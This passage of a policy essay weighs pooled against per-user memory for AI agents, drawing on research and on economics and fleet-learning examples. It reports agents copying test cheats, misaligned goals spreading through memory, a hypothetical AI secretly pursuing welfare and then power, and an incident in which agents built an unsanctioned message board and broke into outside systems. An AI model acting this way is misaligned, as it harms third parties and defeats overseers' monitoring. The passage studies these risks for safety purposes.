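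These experiments study imitation between agents and only partly apply to a memory store. The shared file fits the definition, since it is text outside the weights that later agents read. But it held complete code for the same problem the agent reading it was working on, whereas a library mostly offers lessons from other tasks. Vaid tested this difference by giving agents a new problem and an empty file. Agents that continued in the same conversation had a cheating rate of 70% on the new problem if their first problem had come with an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 168 agents in each group.

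So the habit hardly passed through notes. Vaid calls it an open problem whether a cheat in shared memory would have lasting effects. Skill libraries are still a concern because they keep skills that pass a test. For example, a skill that exploits a flaw in SkillClaw's overnight check would pass it. The library would then distribute a working cheat to every user, marked as approved, which is close to the arrangement that produced the most copying.

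### How a rare disposition could become common

An agent can copy a cheat without caring whether other agents copy it too. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, 2025) considers AIs that do care. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. A misaligned value or goal is one that the people responsible for an AI did not ask for and would not endorse. It spreads memetically when it passes from one instance to another as an idea.

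Mallen's argument starts with a model that behaves well almost all the time. In some unusual context, an instance adopts a bad goal. Without memory, the goal would disappear when the session ends, but an instance with long-term memory can leave a note that makes later instances more likely to adopt the same goal. Those instances can then leave notes of their own.

An instance that wants long-term influence gains a great deal from doing this, because later instances that share its goal will work towards it, whereas an instance that wants only to finish its current task gains nothing from influencing the next one. Influence-seeking goals are therefore the most likely to be written down and passed on, even if they start out no more common than others. Mallen thinks many of these goals are dangerous.

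In Mallen's example, an AI occasionally objects to how its company treats AI systems. It usually responds in a trivial way, but sometimes it leaves a prominent note urging later instances to secretly improve AI welfare. Over time, the concern could become strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company.

The argument assumes that instances write such notes without prompting, that later instances adopt the goal when they could ignore or report it, and that the company fails to notice. The risk also depends on how the store chooses what to keep. A library that keeps only lessons shown to improve test scores would discard a note about AI welfare, unless the instance that wrote it hid it in a useful skill. In 2025 Mallen called the risk speculative because nobody had seen a clear example and it was unclear what kind of memory the goals would spread through.

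The argument does not strictly depend on pooling. A bad goal could spread through one user's private memory for years, but it would control only that user's instances. Mallen therefore suggests splitting memory into separate banks as one remedy.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series of posts, develops the argument in the case of memory shared by many instances. Models sometimes reason about their own goals, for instance when two instructions conflict. If they can save their conclusions to a shared store, this reflection becomes what the post calls "infectious". It could also combine with other changes. For example, an instance might pick up a bad habit from a task that rewards it, reason its way to a more general goal, and pass that goal on to other instances.

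According to the post, these risks are much worse when people cannot read what the system has learned, so memory in text is generally preferable. But the post also points out that if everything an agent has learned is in ordinary text files, the agent can copy itself by copying the files, without having to steal any weights.

### What researchers have seen since

The closest test of Mallen's argument is *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, October 2026), which ran 11 models through 20 two-session scenarios. In the first session, instructions gave the agent a misaligned goal that it could not yet carry out. In the second, an agent with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task inherited the first agent's memory and had the opportunity to act on the goal. The researchers counted a success only if the first agent saved the goal and the second carried it out.

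This happened in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal outright, and in 18% when they described only what the agent believed and cared about. It never happened when the researchers took the goal out of those instructions. Goals could also survive 100 sessions of unrelated work, and weaker models could pass them to more capable ones.

This is good evidence that an ordinary instance will sometimes act on a bad goal it finds in its memory. It doesn't show how often such goals arise. Das and colleagues had to induce them, because current models do not generally pursue them. The main experiment had only one handover, so it could not show a rare goal becoming common. Since each store had one reader at a time, the finding applies to private memory as much as to pooled memory.

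*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring picture. The researchers put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief and an urge to spread it. They used an automated search to find versions that spread well, and counted another agent as infected if its memory file ended up containing text that advocated the belief. In one trial, a concern for whales spread through a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which set up a project to preserve whale sounds.

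Harmful beliefs generally spread less well. Three of the six models the researchers compared, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted a belief in AI supremacy completely. Agents became almost immune when their instructions included a short warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

This does not contradict Mallen's claim about which goals an instance would want to pass on. In the experiment, agents had the same drive to spread every belief, so it measured how readily other agents accepted each one. Agents with an influence-seeking goal could be eager to pass it on while others are reluctant to accept it, and nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger in a real memory store.

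Something similar happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking separate cybersecurity tests set up a message board for themselves and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on groups of AI agents, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Agents also used methods that others had posted, so the board spread skill as well as bad conduct.

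Anderson is cautious about how much spread there was, because an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse. The case shows that instances can build a shared store that nobody gave them and act on what they find there. Nobody appears to have reported the full process that Mallen describes, in which a disposition arises naturally, enters a product's memory and becomes common across the fleet.

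### When a fault spreads and when it dies out

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard epidemic model to populations of agents whose weights stay fixed. A session is susceptible while its context is clean, exposed once it has received unsafe material, infected if it acts on the material or passes it on, and recovered when it corrects itself or somebody resets it.

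A fault must occur in one session before it can spread, and the formula for a pool's chance of encountering a rare situation also applies to rare faults. If one session in a million goes wrong on its own, a fleet that runs a million sessions a day has a 63% chance of at least one such fault each day.

Whether the fault then spreads depends on the average number of new cases that each case causes. In the simplest version of the model this is

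R₀ = (λ/γ) × q,

where λ is the rate at which an infected session passes material to others, γ is the rate at which infected sessions recover, and q is the chance that a recipient becomes infected. The ratio λ/γ is the number of recipients a session reaches before it recovers. If it reaches 20 and each has a 4% chance of infection, R₀ is 0.8, and an outbreak involves 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sessions on average before it dies out. If it reaches 30, R₀ is 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing. Halving the time to recovery would bring it back to 0.6.

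With private memory, a fault can reach only the same user's later sessions, so even one that spreads easily stays in one account. Pooling increases the number of recipients, and in a fleet-wide store a single entry can reach a million instances without any of them passing it on. The most important factor is then how long the entry stays in the store before someone removes it.

Removing the entry may not be enough, because instances that read it may have written their own lessons based on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that recovery requires finding every copy of an entry and everything derived from it. In the epidemic model, a session can also become infected again after someone resets it. Similarly, according to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually built another.

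Wu and colleagues found that agents that did harm 0% to 5% of the time on normal tasks, depending on the AI model, did so in 40% to 95% of cases after inheriting another agent's half-finished harmful work. This supports the epidemic model's main assumption, that agents adopt bad plans far more readily than they invent them. The researchers did not measure R₀ or produce an outbreak.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

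Companies test a model before release and expect the results to hold for every user afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that such tests miss how a system changes as it learns. A coding assistant that works for a security researcher may get better at breaking into systems as a side effect of legitimate work. A medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations may get worse at protecting privacy. Monitoring after release has the same weakness, since companies tune it to the version they tested.

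Retesting the system after every change would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when changes are frequent and differ for each user. They propose running copies through long simulated histories before release, stopping at intervals to test them, and using the results to train monitors that predict how a deployed system will develop. This may not work if small differences in early experience lead to large differences later. Even if every simulated history ends well, a rare sequence of real events could still lead to a bad outcome, so the simulations can prove that a danger exists but can't rule one out.

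Mallen has a similar concern about shared memory. A company could build an artificial memory as large as the real one, but it could not easily reproduce the months over which some notes survived and others did not.

Private memory is harder to check than pooled memory. A provider with a million users has a million diverging memory stores and can test only a sample. If it tests 3,000 stores chosen at random and finds no problem, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one store in 1,000 is bad. That still allows for nearly 1,000 bad stores. The provider may also not be allowed to read the stores, since they contain people's private information.

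Because a pool is a single state, the provider can test the exact library that its users will get, keep the previous version, and restore it if something goes wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend this kind of control, with mechanisms that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict where the learning is heading.

The advantage is limited because an instance usually loads only a few lessons at a time. Two lessons that are harmless separately may be harmful together, and there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five lessons from a library of 1,000. The advantage disappears almost entirely in a system like FederatedSkill, which gives each client its own library made partly from other clients' lessons. A provider would have as many libraries to test as it has users, and one user's bad lesson could still reach the others.

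Reading the library is not a reliable test either. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss 200 posts, once with a hostile first reply and once with a constructive one. A model summarised each discussion into a memory for the agents who joined later. The summaries of the hostile discussions contained no insults, and an automatic filter rated them as safe, but the agents who read them wrote more hostile replies. Cleaning the discussion before summarising it greatly reduced the effect, but cleaning only the summary could leave it in place. An auditor therefore needs to test how instances behave with the library loaded, as well as read its contents.

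The continual-learning post points out that a monitor may not understand what an agent is doing without access to the shared memory, but that this access may bring the monitor under the same influence as the agent.

### Scattered and correlated failures

Suppose per-user memory and fleet-wide memory would each harm an average of 1,000 out of a million users a year. If the faults in per-user memory arise independently, they would harm between 900 and 1,100 users in nearly every year. Fleet-wide memory might harm no one in 999 years out of 1,000, and all million users in the remaining year.

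If the harm is a wrongly rounded figure in a spreadsheet, per-user memory and pooled learning are about equally bad, and the pool may even be better because somebody will notice a million errors sooner than a thousand scattered ones. If the harm is that agents delete backups, the pool is far worse. Businesses that depend on one another would all fail on the same day, and few unaffected instances would be left to help repair the damage. Changed goals are also far worse in a pool, because a whole fleet with the goal of gaining influence could act together, while one instance can't do much with a single user's account.

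A per-user rule stops errors from spreading through shared memory, but private stores can still pick up the same errors in other ways. The stores all serve the same model, so the same experience tends to produce the same bad lesson in many of them. Anderson also distinguishes spread between agents from spread through a shared environment, such as a popular website that affects every agent visiting it. A misleading page could put the same false lesson into thousands of private stores within a day, and the provider would then have to find and remove it from each one.

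How correlated failures compare with scattered ones also depends on how a pool publishes its changes. If a provider tests a library and releases it in numbered versions, a fault can still reach everyone, as with any software update, but the provider has had a chance to catch it. If each edit goes live immediately, as it does by default in SkillClaw's released software, everyone is exposed to a fault before anyone has tested for it. The per-user line treats both pools the same, although the second is much more dangerous.

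## The commercial and safety case for pooling

Providers have good reasons to pool what their agents learn despite these dangers. A pooled lesson can improve the product for people who have yet to use it, and a correction can reach every user as quickly as an error can.

### Learning within one user and across users

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models competition between firms whose products improve with use. It distinguishes within-user learning, such as a Nest thermostat learning one household's preferred temperatures, from across-user learning, such as Google Maps using every driver's journey to predict traffic for all drivers. Per-user memory is within-user learning, and pooled memory is across-user learning.

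In the model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers period after period. To a customer, firm i's product is worth

s_i + f_i(N_i)

per period. Here s_i is the value of the product without any learning, f_i is the firm's learning curve, and N_i is its experience. With across-user learning, N_i counts the periods in which the firm has served the market. With within-user learning, it counts only the periods in which the firm has served that particular customer. A firm will sell below cost for a while if the experience it gains will repay the loss.

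Suppose the incumbent's and entrant's products are equally good without learning. One period of experience adds $10 to a product's value in every later period, and further experience adds nothing. Only the incumbent has this experience. Firms and customers value a dollar next period at 90 cents today.

With across-user learning, no single customer can affect what the entrant knows, so each customer compares only today's products. The entrant has no reason to sell below cost to catch up, because once the two firms were equal, they would compete away their profits. The incumbent can therefore charge $10 above cost in every period, which is worth $100 per customer today.

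Under within-user learning, a customer who tries the entrant for one period loses $10 once, and afterwards has two equally good firms competing for their business. To keep the customer from switching, the incumbent must keep its price within $1 of cost, so its lead is worth only $10. Within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows with use, but customers who foresee this insist on a lower price in return. Hagiu and Wright show that if customers look only at today's products, the incumbent earns as much from within-user learning as from across-user learning. Probably few people think that far ahead when they choose an AI assistant, so private memory may be more profitable than the example suggests.

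Unlike private memory, pooled learning helps a provider win new customers as well as keep existing ones. Someone who has used neither product gets nothing from the incumbent's private memories of other people, but gets the full $10 of pooled learning on the first day.

With either kind of learning, an entrant beats a more experienced incumbent if its own product is at least $1 a period better, because it can then afford to subsidise customers while it catches up. But if both products are free and neither firm can pay people to use them, the entrant's product must be $10 better under across-user learning. Many AI assistants have free versions, so a pooled library could protect a large provider's lead more than it would in a market with flexible prices.

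Hagiu and Wright find that when products learn in both ways, the firm that customers expect to win has a further advantage and can win with a worse product. Each customer wants to stay with one firm to build up a private history, and wants that firm to be the one everyone else will choose so as to benefit from their experience. Suppose two free products start with no experience, and private learning will add $3 of value a period and pooled learning $5. A rival to the expected winner would have to be $2.70 better to be sure of winning. If either kind of learning is absent, the advantage disappears and the better product wins.

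These effects have limits. In a later policy article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue that learning from customers usually protects a firm less than the ordinary network effects of a social network or marketplace. A rival can buy data or improve its algorithms, and a firm may learn most of what it can from a few large customers. The firm also has to keep paying to clean the data and turn it into improvements.

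### What a restriction would cost

Under a per-user rule, many customers would have to pay for the same discovery. In *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, a proposal from the AI company Mozilla.ai, Wilson (2026) complains that every agent "independently rediscovers the same failures", such as undocumented behaviour in a web service or incompatible software versions.

Suppose an update to a popular accounting program breaks the way agents export invoices, and an agent needs $2 of computing to find the solution. If 50,000 customers have private memory, they spend $100,000 in total, whereas a pool would pay the $2 only once. A company that exports 500 invoices pays 0.4 cents for each, while a sole trader who exports one pays the full $2, so private memory is most expensive for small customers relative to their use. New customers also lose out because their memory starts empty, and in the ShareMem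 experiments, sharing helped mainly when a user's own agent had no relevant experience.

Much of this loss would only be a delay, since the accounting company may publish a fix, the provider's staff may add it to their documentation, and an agent can search the web for it. The lessons most likely to disappear are those that nobody thinks are worth writing up. A customer would hardly notice any one of them, but a fleet might find thousands.

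Mozilla.ai has built a shared store for such lessons, called cq. According to its first announcement, *cq*, an agent queries the store before starting unfamiliar work, in case another agent has already solved the problem. Techstrong.it reports that a lesson can be kept to one developer, shared across an organisation, or added to a public commons. Each lesson starts with a low confidence rating, which rises as other agents confirm it. A later release, *cq exchange*, added a hosted service, so users no longer have to run their own server. The project has gained more than 1,100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which shows that developers are interested but not how much the lessons help.

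### Customers who do not want to share

A law firm whose agents find a faster way to review contracts would not want its provider to pass the method on to rival firms. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, calls this the risk of commoditisation, in which a business loses what sets it apart. He notes that OpenAI and others already address it by selling customised models that keep each company's data and lessons separate. This also benefits the provider, because a customised model improves as employees use it, so the company would lose more by switching providers.

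Businesses would like to learn from other companies while keeping their own lessons private. Those with the most valuable methods have the most reason to opt out, so a voluntary pool would probably consist mostly of things companies don't mind sharing, such as fixes for common software. A rule against pooling between organisations might therefore change little for business customers, who already demand separation. It would matter more for consumer products, since individual users cannot negotiate terms with the provider.

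Privacy law discourages pooling when lessons contain personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of such data for new purposes and gives people a right to have it deleted in many circumstances, which is difficult once lessons have been merged. The law does little to stop a provider from sharing a purely technical fix.

### Memory that users own

Some proposals would let people take their private memory with them when they change providers. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes a design in which each person has a single memory, and different assistants request information from it through a control layer. The report came out of a March workshop with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business. The control layer checks the person's permissions, releases only what the task needs and logs every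 access. In the report's example, a student switches mathematics apps and gives the new one her maths results and learning preferences, so it can tailor lessons to her from the first day.

In Hagiu and Wright's terms, the customer brings their experience to the entrant. The incumbent in the earlier example could no longer charge even $1 above cost, because the customer would lose nothing by leaving. Portable memory would have much less effect on a lead gained from pooling. Alice can take her own results with her, but not what the old app learned about teaching from thousands of other students.

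Similar schemes have struggled before. Stanford HAI reports that earlier personal data stores often required people to host their own data and keep adding to it. The companies best placed to build detailed memories also gain most from keeping them in their own products. GDPR and California's privacy law give people rights to move their data, but the technology that would make those rights useful does not yet exist at scale. Anthropic lets developers export agents' memories as files, which helps, but another company's agent may not use them well. Stanford HAI therefore calls for common formats that preserve meaning.

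If a rule permitted only private memory, the only learning providers could compete on would be the kind that ties users to a product. Letting users take their memory to another provider would offset this effect, and it would be compatible with the rule as long as each person's memory affected only their own assistants.

### Whether a restriction would weaken the largest providers

A provider with 100 million users can learn more from pooling than one with 100,000. Under a per-user rule, both would start each new customer with an empty memory store. The larger provider would also lose the advantage of combining private and pooled learning, so the rule could make it easier for small providers to compete.

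But the rule could also protect the leader. Hagiu and Wright argue that privacy rules that slow learning from customers hurt firms that are behind the most, because those firms need new data to catch up. In the extreme case, the incumbent has already learned everything useful, so a rule that stops learning hurts only the entrant. The same reasoning applies to pooled memory. An established provider would keep millions of users with months of private history, and an entrant could not make up for this by offering them a good shared library.

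Pooled skill libraries are still new, so a rule restricting pooling adopted soon would mostly prevent large providers from gaining an advantage they do not yet have. If the rule came after they had built large libraries and let them keep those libraries, it would protect them from new competitors. Legislators could avoid this by requiring them to delete the libraries or by restricting only the largest firms. Hagiu and Wright think limits on incumbents alone might help entrants.

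They could also make the leader share its library with competitors, but customers would not always benefit. An entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's experience for free has less reason to offer low prices to gain experience of its own. In the earlier example with across-user learning, suppose the incumbent has to share everything after one period. Customers gain if the entrant's own product is no better than the incumbent's, or up to 91 cents better. They lose if it is between 91 cents and $10 better, because without sharing the entrant would have competed hard for them from the start.

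### Fleet learning in cars

Carmakers pooled experience long before language models had memory stores. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying in October 2015, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." Tesla collected data from customers' cars, used it to train its driving software, tested the result and sent it out in updates. It also used the data to make road maps that it said were 100 times as detailed as ordinary navigation maps.

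In 2016 Tesla described something closer to a pooled memory store. Radar can make a harmless metal object, such as the curved bottom of a soda can, look dangerous (Fortune, 2016), and a car approaching an overhead sign may be unable to tell whether it will fit underneath. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reprinted the company's plan for dealing with this. At first, cars would only note the positions of signs, bridges and other fixed objects, and compare when they would have braked with what their drivers did. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add the object and its location to a list of safe objects. Cars would start to brake gently on radar evidence alone only when the data showed that false alarms would be rare.

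A driver on an unfamiliar road would benefit from other drivers' trips, and adding an object to the list would not require retraining. The plan also required several cars to agree on each object and gave the system a trial period in which it could not act. SkillClaw's released software includes neither precaution by default.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, learns from its fleet by retraining. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a model called the Critic searches the fleet's driving records for poor decisions. The company generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them and tests it in simulation. It releases the new version only after a safety review.

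Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 15,000 years to cover that distance, so the fleet meets many situations that few drivers ever do. Waymo considers this experience irreplaceable, but it also says that simulation lets it find some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them, so some of the evidence does not have to come from customers.

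The company reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This figure reflects the whole system, including its sensors and maps, so it does not show how much fleet learning contributed.

### Corrections that reach everyone

The safety case for pooling is that a provider can correct a mistake for everyone after it has happened to a few people. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that when an agent behaves badly in a new situation, its developer could quickly teach it to handle similar cases. This might work better than the usual remedy of adding a line to the agent's instructions. However, the post leaves open whether methods that teach skills well will teach proper conduct equally well.

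Pooled evidence also reveals problems that no single user could recognise. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file for one user in 10,000 each month, and a change to the agent doubles that rate. An affected user sees one accident and cannot tell that the rate has changed, but a provider with a million users sees the monthly total rise from about 100 to about 200. Chance alone would usually move the total by only 10 or 20.

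Waymo found a fault this way in 2025 and reported it to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, a new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the feature began to treat some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

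One software release put the fault in all 3,067 Waymo cars that ran it. The first known incident was on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Waymo sent out a second release in stages between 5 and 17 November, which removed the fault from every car within eight weeks of the first known incident. By then the police had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions.

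The fix did not end the problem. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Austin's school district counted five incidents in November after an earlier update. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The fleet-wide software fix had not prevented this human error. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems for a different fault that could let cars drive into motorway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

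The school bus case is evidence about shared software in general. In its report, Waymo does not attribute the fault to anything learned from the fleet, and a ban on pooled memory would not have prevented it. AI companies that give all their users the same weights face the same risk whether or not they pool memory, though pooling adds another way to send changes to everyone.

Whether that extra channel makes users safer depends heavily on how quickly the provider can find and remove a bad lesson. Suppose a bad lesson harms 1,000 of a million users each day, one victim in ten complains, and the provider investigates after 20 complaints. The investigation will start after about five hours, when about 200 people have been harmed. If the provider then takes an hour to delete the lesson, about 40 more people will be harmed, but if it takes 12 days, 12,000 more will be. In a fleet of 10,000 users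 with the same rate of harm, the investigation would also start after about 200 people had been harmed, but that would take 20 days. With a larger pool, the provider can therefore find a fault sooner, but each day it takes to fix the fault harms more people.

This calculation assumes that people notice the harm. If only one victim in 1,000 complains, 20,000 people will be affected before the provider investigates. Some failures are very hard to notice, like the confident wrong answers that Yang and colleagues found in the hospital databases. A pool spreads the damage from such faults without producing many complaints.

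A provider can gain the safety benefits of pooling without letting agents change one another's behaviour automatically. It can gather reports of failures from every user, have its staff write a correction, and test the correction before anyone receives it. Waymo's process is close to this, and Tesla's list also required evidence from several cars. But a strict per-user rule would block even a careful correction if the provider delivered it through stored text, such as a warning that staff add to every assistant's instructions after one user's complaint. Other users would remain unprotected until the provider could put the correction into a new version of the model.

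## Cases that a per-user rule misjudges

A per-user rule would produce other odd results besides blocking a careful correction. Many depend on whether "user" means one person or one customer organisation, so the table shows eight difficult cases under both readings.

| Case | If a user is one person | If a user is one organisation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's research agents share notes, code and skills | Restricted between employees, permitted among one employee's agents | Permitted |
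| A customer with 100,000 staff pools their lessons | Restricted | Permitted |
| One person runs thousands of agents on one memory store | Permitted | Permitted |
| People publish skill files on open marketplaces | Permitted if the marketplace is outside the provider's system | Same |
| Agents read what other agents put on the public web | Permitted if the web counts as outside the system | Same |
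| A provider trains its next model on users' sessions | Permitted, because the rule covers only memory stores | Permitted |
| All users' agents share a list of broken links | Restricted | Restricted |
| A couple or a two-person firm shares one memory store | Restricted | Permitted for the firm, unclear for the couple |

A per-user rule is meant to stop AI systems from improving themselves faster than people can check the results, and to stop one bad lesson from harming many people. Several answers in the table serve neither purpose.

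### Research agents inside an AI company

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Each agent worked in an isolated environment but posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code that the others could download. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

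The experiment does not show how much the forum contributed, because Wen and colleagues did not test a team without one. Agents that received no separate starting directions soon converged on a few ideas, so sharing may have had a downside. One of the best methods made no clear difference when the researchers tried it in Anthropic's production training.

One person can launch all nine agents, so even under the strict reading, their forum and code storage could count as one user's memory. Yet the work is close to the feedback loop that self-modification rules are meant to prevent. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 fix safety failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

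AI companies may already have a lot of shared memory of this kind. In a small survey of AI safety researchers about continual learning, one respondent suggested that agents inside these companies might share much of their state through codebases and skill files, and that continual learning could be closer than the survey's organisers imagined. This was a guess, and the nine researchers whose answers were published agreed on very little. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Five of the seven who answered put the chance of continually learning agents being widespread within three years below 50%, but four of six thought the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would probably be such an agent.

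The effect of a per-user rule depends heavily on whether it counts a codebase as memory. *Agent memory*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, defines agent memory as information or execution state that outlasts a single call to the model and can reach the agent later. By that definition, a codebase is a memory store if agents write to it and later agents read it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. A rule that counted code as memory would affect almost every software company that uses coding agents. If the rule left code out, an AI company could still save its agents' lessons in the codebase as helper programs and comments.

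A drafter could address this by restricting any memory store that agents use to develop more capable AI models, however few people share it. Amodei's proposed waiting period already depends on use in this way. The hard part is deciding what counts as developing more capable models, because the nine agents were using ordinary training methods to do safety research, which most supporters of self-modification rules want more of. This definition fits the rule's purpose much better than the per-user line, but it no longer depends on the number of users.

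### Very large customers and very busy users

A rule that treats each organisation as one user would let a customer with 100,000 employees keep a shared memory for all of them. It would also let a firm with 50 employees keep its own, but it would stop 2,000 such firms from pooling theirs, even though the combined pool would have as many people and tasks as the large customer's and a bad lesson would reach just as many people. If each employee gave the assistant 100 tasks a month, the large customer's memory would draw on 10 million tasks a month. In the invented example used earlier to compare pool sizes, that memory would cover the next task's situation 77% of the time after a month, compared with 35% for a single small firm's.

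One argument for treating a single employer's store differently from one shared by 2,000 firms is that the employer has managers who can inspect the store and answer for its mistakes, whereas the firms have only the provider in common. That is a reason to care about whether anyone reviews the store, and a large employer may not. Anthropic reports that agents at Netflix remember corrections people make mid-conversation, which replaces manual updates to prompts and skills.

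Data pooled from one employer's staff can also be enough to improve a product for everyone else. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, tested its coding assistant with data from Microsoft employees and found that users accepted more of its suggestions. GitHub used the data to train a model, but it could have put the employees' sessions in a memory store instead.

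A limit on the number of people who share a store would remove the special treatment of large employers, but it would not restrict one person with thousands of agents. That person would always pass the noninterference test, because there is only one user. The arrangement is also technically feasible, because Anthropic's memory service lets many agents work on the same store at once without overwriting one another. Wen and colleagues, who foresee running thousands of research agents in parallel, put the cost at about $22 per agent-hour. At that price, 1,000 agents would cost $22,000 an hour, which few individuals but many companies could pay.

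A per-user rule serves only one of its two purposes in this case, because a bad lesson would affect only one customer's work but the store could still improve as quickly as a large pool. To restrict such a store, a rule would have to limit the amount of experience that feeds it, measured perhaps in tasks or hours of agent work. The rule would also have to apply that limit to the combined total of any stores that exchange lessons, because otherwise the customer could split a large store into ten small ones and copy the best entries between them.

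Volume is also an imperfect measure. Agents that process a million nearly identical invoices may learn very little, while the nine research agents made rapid progress in 800 hours. A volume limit low enough to cover the research agents would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

### Skill marketplaces and the public web

Lessons can also spread without any provider pooling them. A user can publish a useful skill file that their assistant wrote, and a stranger's agent can load it the next day. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 282,200 public GitHub repositories held 3.8 million skill files in July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. About half were exact copies of others in the collection. People copy skills between repositories without formal review, and nobody yet knows how many were written by agents.

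The noninterference test leaves out a trick that user A explains to user B over lunch, and a skill that A uploads and B downloads is similar. For the rule's purpose, it matters whether a marketplace improves agents as a pooled library might, and it seems to be slower. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,462 software engineering skills in people's projects back to originals in a public registry called skills.sh. Three quarters of the skills were nearly word-for-word copies when they entered the project. Developers never changed 1,295 of the 2,462 afterwards, and 40% of those unchanged skills lacked an update that the original had since received.

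Slow copying limits compounding because improvements to the original often fail to reach the agents that use copies. Corrections often fail to reach them too, so a dangerous instruction may remain in thousands of other projects after its author removes it from the original.

People who install skills are also unreliable reviewers. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines 84,200 public skills and their edit histories. Few of the skills included much on checking results or recovering from failures. When developers edited a skill to make it more secure, an automatic scanner usually found no reduction in risk.

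It makes sense to treat a marketplace differently from an automatic feed. The 2026 survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* distinguishes registries, where users pull skills, from systems such as SkillClaw, which push skills to users. A rule could count a skill as pooled only if it reaches users who did not choose it.

The exemption for marketplaces should also apply only when a person decides to install the skill, because agents can now do the choosing. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) presents software that selects and combines skills for each task. With collections of 200, 1,000 and 200,000 skills, agents that used it did better than agents without skills. If software picks from 200,000 skills while an agent is working, the user has no more say than a SkillClaw user has.

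The public web is harder to fit into a definition. An agent might work out why a web service keeps rejecting its requests and post the answer to a forum, where other people's agents find it by searching. If the noninterference test covered the web, almost any agent with a browser would fail it, because A's agent could write a page that B's agent later reads. If the test excluded the web, agents could use a public page as shared memory. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they set up a message board during cybersecurity tests.

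Mozilla.ai's cq falls between these two examples. Agents query its public commons automatically, as they would a provider's library, but no model provider has to run it, so a rule that applies only to providers would not cover it. The rule could instead cover any store that someone sets up so that agents can learn from other people's agents, whoever runs it. Ordinary web pages would then stay outside the rule. A message board that agents created without anyone's knowledge would also stay outside it, but no definition would help people detect such a board.

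### Retraining as delayed pooling

A provider that cannot pool lessons in a memory store can still train them into its next model. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains that many AI tools collect data by default on how people use them and use it to improve. At OpenAI, this data includes individuals' chats and Codex coding sessions, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If people who have opted out rate an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

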